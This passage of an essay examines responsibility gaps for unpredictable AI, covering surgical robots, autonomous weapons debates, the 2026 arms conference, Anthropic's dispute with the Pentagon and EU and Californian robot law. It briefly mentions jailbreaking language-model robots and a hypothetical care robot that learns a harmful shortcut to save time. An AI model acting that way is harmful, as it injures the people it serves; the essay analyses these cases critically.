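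A surgeon supervised throughout and had to tell the robot which stage of the operation it had reached. The software was meant to identify the stage from the video, but that part failed with the camera used in the live operations, a typical failure for a network used in conditions unlike those in its training. The researchers had also constrained the network with fixed rules. The cutting current could flow only if, among other things, the network signalled for it twice in a row, the instrument's jaws were closed and a human operator's safety switch allowed it.

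Boddington's judgement still holds for the robots she was discussing, but TruDi weakens her reason for it, which was that the surgeon steers. A surgeon who holds the instrument but sees it in the wrong place on a screen has less control than the word "steer" suggests. Her reason does not apply to the rabbit experiment, because the surgeon was not steering for much of the operation. Medicine is still better prepared for such machines than Arizona was for Uber's cars. An ethics committee approved the work on animals, and the first human patients, unlike Elaine Herzberg, could refuse to take part.

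It is less clear how a regulator would approve later changes to a robot of this kind. A manufacturer can test a retrained mole classifier on stored photographs, because its answers do not change the photographs. But tissue moves when a robot pulls it, which affects what the robot must do next. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs and found that those that best predicted the surgeon's recorded movements tended to be less safe when they controlled the arms in a simulator. A change control plan that set a minimum accuracy on recorded operations could therefore lead to approval of the more dangerous robot.

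## Autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be predicted

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an uncrewed aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. The aircraft is an *autonomous weapon system*, meaning that once someone activates it, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Sparrow stipulates that its sensors worked and its orders were clear. It registered the surrender and attacked anyway, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial when an autonomous weapon does it.

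### Programmer, commander, machine

He rules out three candidates for blame, starting with the programmers. They would be to blame if they had been careless, but they might not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the army accepted that risk by using it. Or the weapon may have learned from its surroundings and made a choice they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

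Armed forces usually prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for an autonomous weapon, as they do for artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that a shell may land in the wrong place, and is held responsible if one does. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the attack but don't determine it. The more independent the weapon is, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choices.

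Sparrow argues that nobody can hold an autonomous weapon responsible unless they can punish it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or scrap it, but none of this would be punishment unless people could feel sorry for the robot, and feel that they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, and sending it to its death would be no better than sending a human soldier, so there would be little point in building it.

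Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to deserve punishment.

To conclude from this elimination that the weapons are wrong to use, Sparrow also needs the premise that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, particularly those of civilians. He defends this premise in two ways. First, accepting responsibility for killing enemies is the least respect we owe them, and without it we treat them "like vermin". Their families are also entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. Second, if nobody can be prosecuted for war crimes, people will fight wars more brutally. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons that *typically* kill without anyone being responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel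 mines.

Sparrow's remark about artillery limits his argument. If a weapon's autonomy means only that nobody can always predict what it will do, he accepts that the comparison with artillery "may be close enough" and that the commander is responsible. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank, for reasons that are hard to trace in its weights, is much more like a stray shell than a war criminal. Matthias's argument would cover that drone because it relies only on unpredictability. Sparrow's applies only to machines that in some sense choose their own ends, and he did not think any existing weapon did so.

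### A person who approves each attack

An army could avoid the problem by having a person approve every attack, but Sparrow expects armies to gradually abandon this safeguard. Air combat may soon be too fast for a person to make decisions, and an enemy can jam the radio link between the weapon and its supervisor. Once one country removes the supervisor, others will be under pressure to do the same.

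Approval may also give a person less control than it appears to. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display shows other aircraft as icons that a computer has labelled friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on the computer to identify the target. Something similar had already happened in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

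Many armed forces are adopting AI in roughly this form. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that armies mostly combine autonomous weapons with human soldiers, which debates comparing the two overlook. The person who approves the attack is then an obvious candidate to become a moral crumple zone.

### One civilian for every hundred combatants

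Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, reject Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda and forced them to fight. Simpson and Müller hold that the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the resulting killings. It is at least negligent to give a weapon to someone who lacks the skill and judgement to use it. They conclude that people who deploy a nearly autonomous robot are likewise responsible for its unjust killings.

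Sparrow could reply that Kony wanted unjust killings. Even a better-intentioned commander who armed children would be negligent, because children are known to be bad at using weapons properly. An army that had tested a robot for years and found it more careful than its soldiers would not be negligent in that way. If this robot then bombed a surrendering column, we could not work out whom to blame from the comparison with Kony.

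Simpson and Müller compare well-made machines to bridges, which can collapse without anybody being culpable. Every engineered system has what they call a *tolerance level*, the reliability it morally or legally ought to have, given its cost, its value and who bears the risk. A builder who puts too much sand in the concrete is to blame if the bridge falls down, but nobody is to blame if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a bridge that met its tolerance level.

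For weapons, governments would set the standard, engineers would build to it and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions the standard allowed for. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the deaths that resulted. But suppose the standard permits one attack on a civilian for every 100 attacks on combatants, and the weapon meets that standard. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody is then blameworthy for the civilian deaths. They call this a "blameworthiness gap" and deny that it makes the weapon wrong to use.

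They recognise that this arrangement protects the attacking army's soldiers and that civilians on the other side have not agreed to it. To decide whether it is fair, they compare imaginary policies for a population of 20 million.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
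| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe in order to protect the rest. Simpson and Müller consider that unjust. Policy G reduces everyone's risk, though not equally. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble G by removing the danger to the attacker's soldiers and reducing the danger to the enemy's civilians. They therefore require that the weapons expose those civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible.

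The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a civilian's risk depends on the number of attacks as well as the error rate. Suppose human crews kill two civilians in every 100 attacks and robots kill one. (The figures are invented.) An army that risks no pilots might attack three times as often:

1,000 × 0.02 = 20 civilian deaths with crews, and 3,000 × 0.01 = 30 with robots

Simpson and Müller mention the worry that autonomous weapons make it too easy to go to war, but they treat it as a separate issue. It seems to belong inside their first condition, because more frequent wars could leave civilians worse off even if each attack is safer.

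Someone also has to find out what the error rate is. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 300 realistic trials, its true error rate could still be 1%, since a weapon that bad would pass all 300 about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

A weapon's test results from one place may not hold in another. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* gives the example of a rifle, which jams less often in a temperate forest than in a swamp or a sandy desert. People have long known that sand jams rifles, but nobody has a list of the conditions that make a neural network fail, and the enemy will be searching for them.

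Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons will meet their conditions most easily in the air, underwater, in space and in nearly uninhabited areas. This is plausible, because a mistake there is unlikely to kill a civilian. They sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban". But their conditions would forbid using a weapon in a city where nobody can estimate its error rate, because nobody could then show that it makes civilians there safer.

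### Signing for it in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept most of Sparrow's argument but think he missed a candidate for responsibility. A president or general could agree in advance to take the blame for whatever the robots did, an arrangement they call "blank check" responsibility. The person who signs need not have caused the killing, because the agreement connects them to it. A ship's captain similarly accepts blame for the officers' actions as part of the job. Scapegoating is normally unfair because the scapegoat has no choice, but a president would consent to it in return for the prestige of high office, and would get the credit if the robots behaved well. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse these weapons, and say that nobody should deploy them if nobody is willing to sign.

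Consent deals with some of the unfairness that worried Sparrow, but it doesn't make anyone guilty. If a woman volunteered to serve her brother's sentence for murder, the person in prison would not be the murderer. Likewise, the general is to blame for a reckless deployment of the robots with or without a signature, and if the deployment was reasonable, the signature only allows us to punish someone who does not deserve it. In *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener rejects the proposal and argues instead that people can take on a duty to answer for the harm simply by saying so, which is a more modest and more believable claim.

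The signature would still be useful because it would give one identifiable person a strong reason to ask, before any attack, how the weapon had performed in tests. Champagne and Tonkens suggest surveying serving officers on whether they would sign, and widespread refusal would be good evidence that the weapon was not ready. A signature would work less well if it came from a head of state who expected never to face a court.

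### Does a just war need a culprit?

Königs disputes Sparrow's premise about just war. The usual principles of conduct in war are to attack only military targets, to keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and to use the least harmful means available. Königs argues that whether an attack meets these principles depends on what it did and to whom. Bombing the surrendering soldiers would violate them even if a guilty general could be tried for it, and an attack that met all three would be just in this respect even if nobody was responsible for it.

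Königs doesn't think respect for the enemy justifies adding a fourth principle about responsibility. If an army has to choose between sending a message of respect and saving one life, it should save the life. It could show respect in other ways, such as with a monument to the dead or a minute's silence. What counts as disrespectful is also partly a matter of convention, as Sparrow later acknowledged. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) defends autonomous targeting in some circumstances, but still looks for what is wrong with it.

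Those who side with Sparrow can fairly reply to the first point that the principles of war are instructions to people. The rule about military targets, for example, requires whoever plans an attack to check what they are attacking. If nobody has that duty in a particular case, we can regret the result, but we cannot say that anyone should have acted differently. Sparrow also said the families are owed an explanation of who decided and why, and a monument is a poor substitute for that.

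Sparrow's argument requires that somebody be culpable for every wrongful death, but these replies show only that somebody must have duties before the attack and must account for it afterwards. Soldiers with rifles sometimes kill civilians through honest and reasonable mistakes, and few people conclude that rifles are incompatible with a just war. Königs is also right that saving lives matters more than sending a message, so long as the weapon does save lives.

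### Tracking and tracing

By the early 2010s, campaigners were calling for "meaningful human control" over weapons, but they had no agreed definition of it. Filippo Santoni de Sio, who later distinguished the four responsibility gaps, and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They begin with the same theory that Matthias used, that of Fischer and Ravizza. On this theory, people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to processes made up of people, machines and organisations together. Such a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

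- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Sparrow's aircraft fails the first condition. The soldiers' surrender was a decisive reason not to attack, and the aircraft detected it but did not respond to it. An aircraft that could not recognise a surrender would also fail. If the relevant reasons include those in the laws of war, an aircraft that obeyed a commander who wanted to kill prisoners would fail too.

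The aircraft would meet the second condition, tracing, if a commander had seen the test results, knew that it might ignore a surrender, and accepted that she would have to answer for it. It would fail the condition if it had changed so much through learning that nobody could understand what it might do. Sparrow would conclude from this failure that nobody is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would see it as a reason to redesign the aircraft or leave it on the ground, and would hold that whoever has the power to do so has a duty to do it.

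Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack or predict each shot. The soldiers at the Patriot battery approved the attack but still had little control over what mattered, because the system did not respond to the fact that the aircraft was British. A ship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles on the open sea might meet both conditions without anyone approving each shot, if the captain understands it and switches it on only when no other aircraft are near. The definition is therefore better than the common demand for a "human in the loop".

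The definition doesn't specify how reliably a weapon has to track the relevant reasons. No soldier recognises every surrender, so the standard cannot be perfection, and somebody has to choose what failure rate to accept. Simpson and Müller leave the same choice to governments, which set the tolerance level.

### What the Red Cross would ban

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed three new rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. The second would ban those designed or used to attack people. The third would restrict other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets, how long and how widely they operate, and the situations in which armies use them. It would also require a person to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

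The first rule refers to a weapon's *effects*. If it applied to behaviour, it would ban far too much, since nobody can say in advance exactly what a neural network will do. The captain cannot say which missile the ship's gun will hit first, but can be fairly sure that on an empty sea it will hit nothing else. The same gun beside a busy airport would have unpredictable effects. The rule therefore applies to how people use a weapon as well as to its design, and what it bans depends heavily on how strictly one reads "sufficiently".

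The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. Weapons must undergo realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. They must keep to the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. If a weapon's operation changes, for instance through machine learning, the department must test it again. Senior officials must normally approve a weapon before development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases, and the deputy secretary can waive the approval requirement in an emergency.

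| | Red Cross proposal | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that are not sufficiently predictable | Banned | Testing and senior approval |
| Attacks on people | Banned | Allowed after the same process |
| Time and area of operation | Limited by treaty | Must match the commander's intentions |
| Who can change the rule | The states in the treaty | The department |

The directive gives more detailed engineering guidance, and its rule on retesting directly addresses Matthias's worry about machines that change. Its drawback is that the organisation that wants the weapon also decides whether the weapon is good enough.

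### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

A treaty could remove that conflict of interest. States have been discussing one since 2014 under the United Nations' Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC asked them to finish negotiating it by 2026.

The convention held its five-yearly review conference in Geneva in November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort to start negotiating binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to such rules. But the convention's 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and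 Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was cut back during the final night. Løvold favours a treaty and writes as a critic. At around two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

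A group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, after which states will decide whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. On 3 December, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), the ICRC urged states to return to the idea of a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

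Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with the 1997 Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines. Many countries joined that treaty and destroyed their stockpiles, although the United States and Russia never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably stigmatize them, but it would not bind some of the countries best able to build them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

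While the diplomats argued, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to set a limit by contract. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) uses the later court opinion to describe what followed. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on the 26th.

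The two sides were mostly arguing about different things, Anthropic about reliability and the department about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to control them. He added that Anthropic had offered to help with research to improve reliability. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

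The two claims are compatible. A supplier that knows its product is unsuitable for some purpose should say so, and under the ACM's principle 2.5 it might have to refuse to supply it for that use. Governments have better standing than companies to decide how a country defends itself, and officers would have reason to worry about a supplier that could object in the middle of a war. But the authority to use a weapon does not make it more reliable. Sparrow thought that programmers who disclose a weapon's limitations pass the responsibility to the people who deploy it. Anthropic wanted to do more than disclose limitations, while the department wanted to make the decision itself.

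The phrase "any lawful use" would settle more if the law were clearer. No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, and the directive is a policy that the department can rewrite. A promise to stay within the law therefore leaves the department largely free to decide how reliable a weapon must be.

On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged this in court. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department, finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion about national security. The case concerned a 2018 procurement law, so the ruling did not settle whether language models are fit to control weapons. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the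 company has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

### Commanders and weapons lawyers

Britain, like Russia, denies that autonomous weapons need new law. *What is meant by "an accountability gap"?* quotes Britain's view that there is "no gap" in how the laws of war apply to these weapons, partly because those laws already govern how states develop and buy weapons.

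Under the doctrine of command responsibility, as set out in the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders answer for war crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits Sparrow's aircraft badly because it assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. A commander might also have had no warning of the first attack. After that attack she would know of the danger, and she would have to ground every aircraft of that type, since they may all run the same software.

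A more direct approach judges the commander for her own decision to launch the weapon. The laws of war already forbid attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. If she knows she cannot predict whom the aircraft will kill in a crowded town, she does wrong by sending it there, whatever it then does. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and argues that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology.

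That is persuasive as ethics, but criminal law leaves a gap for harm that is neither deliberate nor an innocent accident. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, saying the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. No autonomous weapon was involved. If careless mistakes by people rarely lead to a trial, careless reliance on a machine is unlikely to lead to one more often. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative* therefore has a good case for rethinking how the law of war crimes deals with errors, though the problem is older than AI.

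The other duty applies before any attack. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews. In principle this duty covers unpredictability well, because a lawyer who cannot find out what a weapon is likely to hit cannot conclude that it is lawful.

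In practice such a review is weaker than the approval of a medical device. The lawyers need test results from conditions like those in which the army will fight, and must decide when retraining has in effect produced a new weapon. Article 36 does not address either issue. A weapons review could fix the tests and the limits in advance, as the FDA's change control plans do for a similar problem. But the FDA is independent of the manufacturers, whereas a state reviews its own weapons. Few states are known to do so systematically, and they rarely publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has ever rejected a weapon for being too unpredictable.

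## General-purpose robots and the 2025 proposal for rules on embodied AI

A robot that clears tables and folds laundry is far less dangerous than a weapon, but its possible actions are harder to list. A conventional factory arm repeats a fixed set of movements, such as welding the same twelve points on every car door. Its engineers can write down every position it will pass through, fence off that space, and set the power to cut off whenever someone opens the gate.

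A general-purpose robot often runs on a *vision-language-action model*. This is a network like the ones behind chatbots, except that it takes in camera images as well as words, and some of the tokens it predicts stand for small movements, such as closing the gripper slightly. When someone says "put the milk away", the model predicts one movement after another until the milk is in the fridge, even though nobody wrote a program for handling milk.

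Suppose such a robot knows 50 actions, 300 objects and 100 places to put them. (The figures are invented.) The number of possible single steps is

50 × 300 × 100 = 1.5 million

and the number of three-step sequences is that figure cubed, or about 3.4 × 10^18. Testing one sequence per second would take more than 100 billion years. Most of the sequences are harmless, but some of them put bleach in the kettle, and the maker cannot find these by working through a list. Bostrom and Yudkowsky made the same point with their toaster, whose designer can picture everything it will do.

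### A robot with a person inside the headset

The best-known home robot on sale is NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X. It costs about $20,000, but an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) describes hands that can sense touch and control their force, but says the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

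There seem to be no public figures on how often NEO drops things, breaks them or hurts anyone. Waymo, by contrast, has to report its crashes. Even if 1X published a record, it would reveal little about the software as long as remote operators were doing much of the work. A glass might break because of the operator, the neural network or a delay in the connection.

### Four kinds of risk

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body. It classifies the risks as physical, informational, economic and social.

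The physical risks include deliberate harm and accidents. Researchers have shown that robots built on language models can be vulnerable to *jailbreaking*, in which someone words a request so that the model ignores its safety rules. A jailbroken robot could cause a collision. Accidents can happen because the model does not understand a situation, so a humanoid might set a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Robots trained in simulation also tend to behave differently in the real world, a problem known as the reality gap.

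The informational risks are false statements and loss of privacy. For example, a robot that walks around a home can record visitors who never agreed to it. The economic risks are lost jobs, greater inequality and the concentration of power among the robots' owners. The social risks include discrimination, unclear responsibility for harm and emotional dependence on robots.

The proposal covers a wide range of risks, and only some of them come from unpredictability. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that the economic risks may arise because the robots work too well. A warehouse worker who loses a job to a perfectly reliable robot has a serious complaint that has nothing to do with whether the designers could predict the robot's behaviour.

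### Where the existing rules run out

Perlo and colleagues then examine how well American, British and EU rules for conventional robots, self-driving vehicles and AI agents without bodies cover these risks. They find that the rules cover physical and informational risks best. They also find a significant lack of rules on emotional attachment and all three economic risks for each technology.

Even the better rules do not transfer easily to general-purpose robots. Britain can make a named company responsible for a self-driving car because it already had extensive law about drivers, but no comparable law covers home helpers. In the United States, a proposed federal programme would require participating developers of self-driving vehicles to disclose how they train and oversee those vehicles, but it is unclear which agency would require such disclosures for other robots. The EU has a broad law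 on machinery, but the laboratories that now test materials and locks are poorly equipped to evaluate a robot's judgement.

The 2025 proposal calls for robots to pass safety evaluations and obtain a certificate before the public can use them. Each robot would come with a "model card" stating how the developer trained it, how it scored on safety tests, and where it is meant to operate. The requirements would depend on the risk, so a toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine. Industry standards would require a "black box" that records what the robot sensed, and if possible its reasoning, in the minutes before an accident.

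The proposal covers liability in less detail. It raises the question of whether the fault should lie with the person who gave the last instruction, the software developer or the original manufacturer, but mostly leaves the answer to governments. It does recommend naming a responsible company, as Britain does for cars. It also suggests that the manufacturer might be liable if it has not trained the robot adequately for a particular setting or if it fails to supply a safety update.

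### "Self-evolving behaviour" in European law

The EU law in question is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive.

The regulation requires an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, to assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" before it is sold. A safety component is a part or piece of software meant to protect people, such as a vision system that stops a robot arm when someone comes near. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, lists the notified body's involvement as obligatory. When a manufacturer builds such a system into its own machine, the compulsory assessment covers only that system. Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, although Perlo and colleagues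 write as if outside testing were the general rule.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term most obviously means a system that keeps learning in use. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it may also cover networks whose weights stay fixed after training, if their behaviour adapts to circumstances. Intertek sells compliance services, so it would benefit from the broader reading, but the question still matters because most AI systems in use have fixed weights. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editors of the Commission's official guide had still not agreed by October 2026 on the chapter about AI safety functions. The official guide will not be binding.

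The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed which law governs AI in machinery. Without this amendment, manufacturers would have had to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's detailed requirements, an overlap that Perlo and colleagues had called confusing. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on the content of those requirements.

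### A faster way to lift a patient

Suppose a care home in Belgium buys a robot in the spring of 2027 to move residents from bed to wheelchair. The manufacturer designed it to learn from each lift and save time. A separate program with fixed rules stops the arms if they grip too hard. After four months, the robot has learned that starting abruptly cuts a lift from 60 seconds to 40. It lifts an 84-year-old woman this way and dislocates her shoulder. The fixed program does not stop the arms, because they never grip too hard.

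| Rule in the Machinery Regulation | How it applies to the injury | What Perlo and colleagues would add |
|---|---|---|
| The control system must prevent learned changes that could create a hazard | The manufacturer broke this rule | Safety tests before sale, which could include lifting frail people |
| The risk assessment must cover hazards foreseeable from the intended learning | It should have covered faster lifts | A public statement of which patients and settings the robot suits |
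| The robot must keep to its defined task and movement space | It did | Little |
| A notified body must assess learning systems that perform a safety function | Probably does not apply, because the learning was meant to save time | A certificate for the whole robot |
| The manufacturer must enable records of safety decisions and their retention for a year | Covers the grip program but probably not the choice of lift | A record of everything the robot sensed, and its reasoning if possible |

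The regulation covers the most important fact, that the machine taught itself something dangerous. The manufacturer could not have predicted this lift, but it had rewarded speed in a machine that handles fragile people, so it could foresee that some lifts would become too rough. It should have capped the acceleration, much as the elevator manufacturer in Matthias's example should have installed the five-minute rule. The robot's manufacturer must now correct, withdraw or recall the robots immediately and notify the authorities.

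The weak point is the outside assessment, which is required only if the software that learns has a safety function. The program that hurt her learns to work faster, but it has no safety function. The grip program has one, but it does not learn. A manufacturer could therefore sell the robot before any independent expert had examined how its lifts might change. The proposal to certify the whole robot would make a real difference here.

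The records would also be of limited use to the woman, because the regulation requires them only so that a manufacturer can prove its compliance to a national authority that asks. She would need another law to see them or to obtain compensation.

Some of these rules may not apply if the robot works elsewhere or its maker sells it as something else. If it counts as a medical device, the more specific EU law on such devices applies instead wherever it covers the same risks. The regulation also excludes many household appliances intended for domestic use. The maker of a humanoid that washes dishes could argue that the robot is such an appliance. If that argument succeeded, the rules on learning would not apply in a private home, where there is no trained carer to press the stop button.

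### A certificate or a watchful eye

The care robot would probably have passed a good test in the spring, since it had not yet learned to start abruptly. Speakers at an AI summit in Singapore on 20 and 21 May 2026 were worried about this kind of case. MLex (2026) reports that the discussions pointed towards governing robots through simulation, repeated testing and continuous monitoring rather than one-time certification alone.

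Suthen Thomas Paradatheth, the chief technology officer of Grab, said the company is piloting delivery robots and autonomous vehicles in Singapore's Punggol district. Grab starts with simulation, moves to closed and open courses, and tries a few robots before it deploys hundreds. It then tracks their performance because, he said, "there's a long tail of issues that could emerge".

Arithmetic supports Paradatheth. Suppose a lifting robot injures someone once in every 50,000 lifts, and a laboratory tests it on 10,000. (The figures are invented.) The expected number of injuries in the test is 0.2, and there is about an 82% chance of seeing none. But 500 robots that each perform 20 lifts a day will together perform

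500 × 20 = 10,000 lifts a day

and injure somebody every five days on average. A company that watches its fleet would learn within weeks what the laboratory would probably miss.

But it would learn this from people being injured, which is the case for keeping the certificate. Monitoring protects the public only if it picks up warning signs before anybody gets hurt. In the Belgian care home, the average lift had become a third shorter, which was a clear warning sign, but someone had to have decided beforehand that such a change should stop the robot. A certificate could require that decision by setting the limits within which the robot may learn and the readings that must stop it, as the change plans for medical devices can. Companies eager to deploy robots also have an interest in replacing a test they might fail with monitoring they carry out themselves.

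Monitoring also creates problems that certification does not. A robot that continuously reports on its work in a bedroom puts the people there under surveillance, and Perlo and colleagues admit that their black boxes would give hackers new data to steal. It is also unclear who should monitor the robots. MLex describes robots as the joint product of AI developers, manufacturers, chip suppliers and platform companies, any of which might assume that another is checking the data. The British approach of naming one company in advance would help more than another technical standard.

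### Can ordinary safety engineering cope?

In *The embodied algorithm*, robotics lecturer Raper (2025) says that combining AI with robots in factories and supply chains creates "a new ethical paradigm", because it adds physical risks to those of the software. She asks, for instance, what biased software might do once it controls a physical system. This is a good question, but answering it does not obviously require a new ethics. If a robot is worse at detecting people with dark skin, its maker has exposed them to greater danger without justification, and engineers already know they should test for this and correct it.

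Although Perlo and colleagues identify policy gaps, they warn governments not to "reinvent the policy wheel". They call "embodied AI" partly a marketing term and point out that researchers have studied robot safety for decades. International standards already cover industrial robots (ISO 10218) and service robots (ISO 13482), and in May 2025 ISO announced plans for one on humanoids.

Engineers also have methods that do not depend on predicting what a robot will try to do. One that Perlo and colleagues mention is the *control barrier function*. The engineer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the situation is safe, such as the distance between the robot's arm and a person, minus a margin of 10 centimetres. A separate program then checks every movement the network proposes and alters it if necessary, so that

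rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant. If α is 2 per second, an arm with 50 centimetres to spare may approach at up to 100 centimetres per second. With 5 centimetres to spare it must slow to 10, and at zero it may come no closer. The network can propose anything it likes, and the arm will still stop short of the person, provided that the sensors and motors work properly.

The ethics of the care home case seems equally familiar. A human carer who invented a quicker way to lift people and tried it on a frail woman without asking anyone would be in serious trouble, and existing moral principles explain why. The manufacturer that let its robot do this has failed in much the same duty.

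This case is strongest for hazards that engineers can measure, such as speed, force and distance. It is weaker for the glass of milk on the tilted table, where recognising the danger requires understanding what the objects are and what will happen next. No one can write a barrier function for every mistake a robot could make in a kitchen. But makers can restrict their robots to the places and tasks they have tested, and they have commercial reasons to start that way. Zhao Yuli of Galbot, a Chinese company whose humanoids already work in shops and warehouses, told the Singapore summit that semi-structured industrial sites would probably come first because conditions there are easier to control.

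## Two liability laws: California's ban on blaming the AI and the EU's product directive

The Machinery Regulation does not provide compensation for the woman injured in the Belgian care home. Two recent laws deal with harm from machines that do things nobody planned. California's stops defendants from blaming the AI, and the EU's extends strict liability for defective products to software.

### "The AI did it"

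Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2026. It began as the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which passed its final votes 78–0 and 38–0. The section bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Its definition of AI is broad enough to cover both Matthias's lift and a chatbot whose weights never change.

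The law firm Baker Botts points out in *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* that the ban covers the whole supply chain, from the company that trained a model to a business that deploys it with little idea of how it works. Unlike Britain's rule for self-driving cars, the ban does not name one responsible company in advance, so injured people still have to work out whom to sue.

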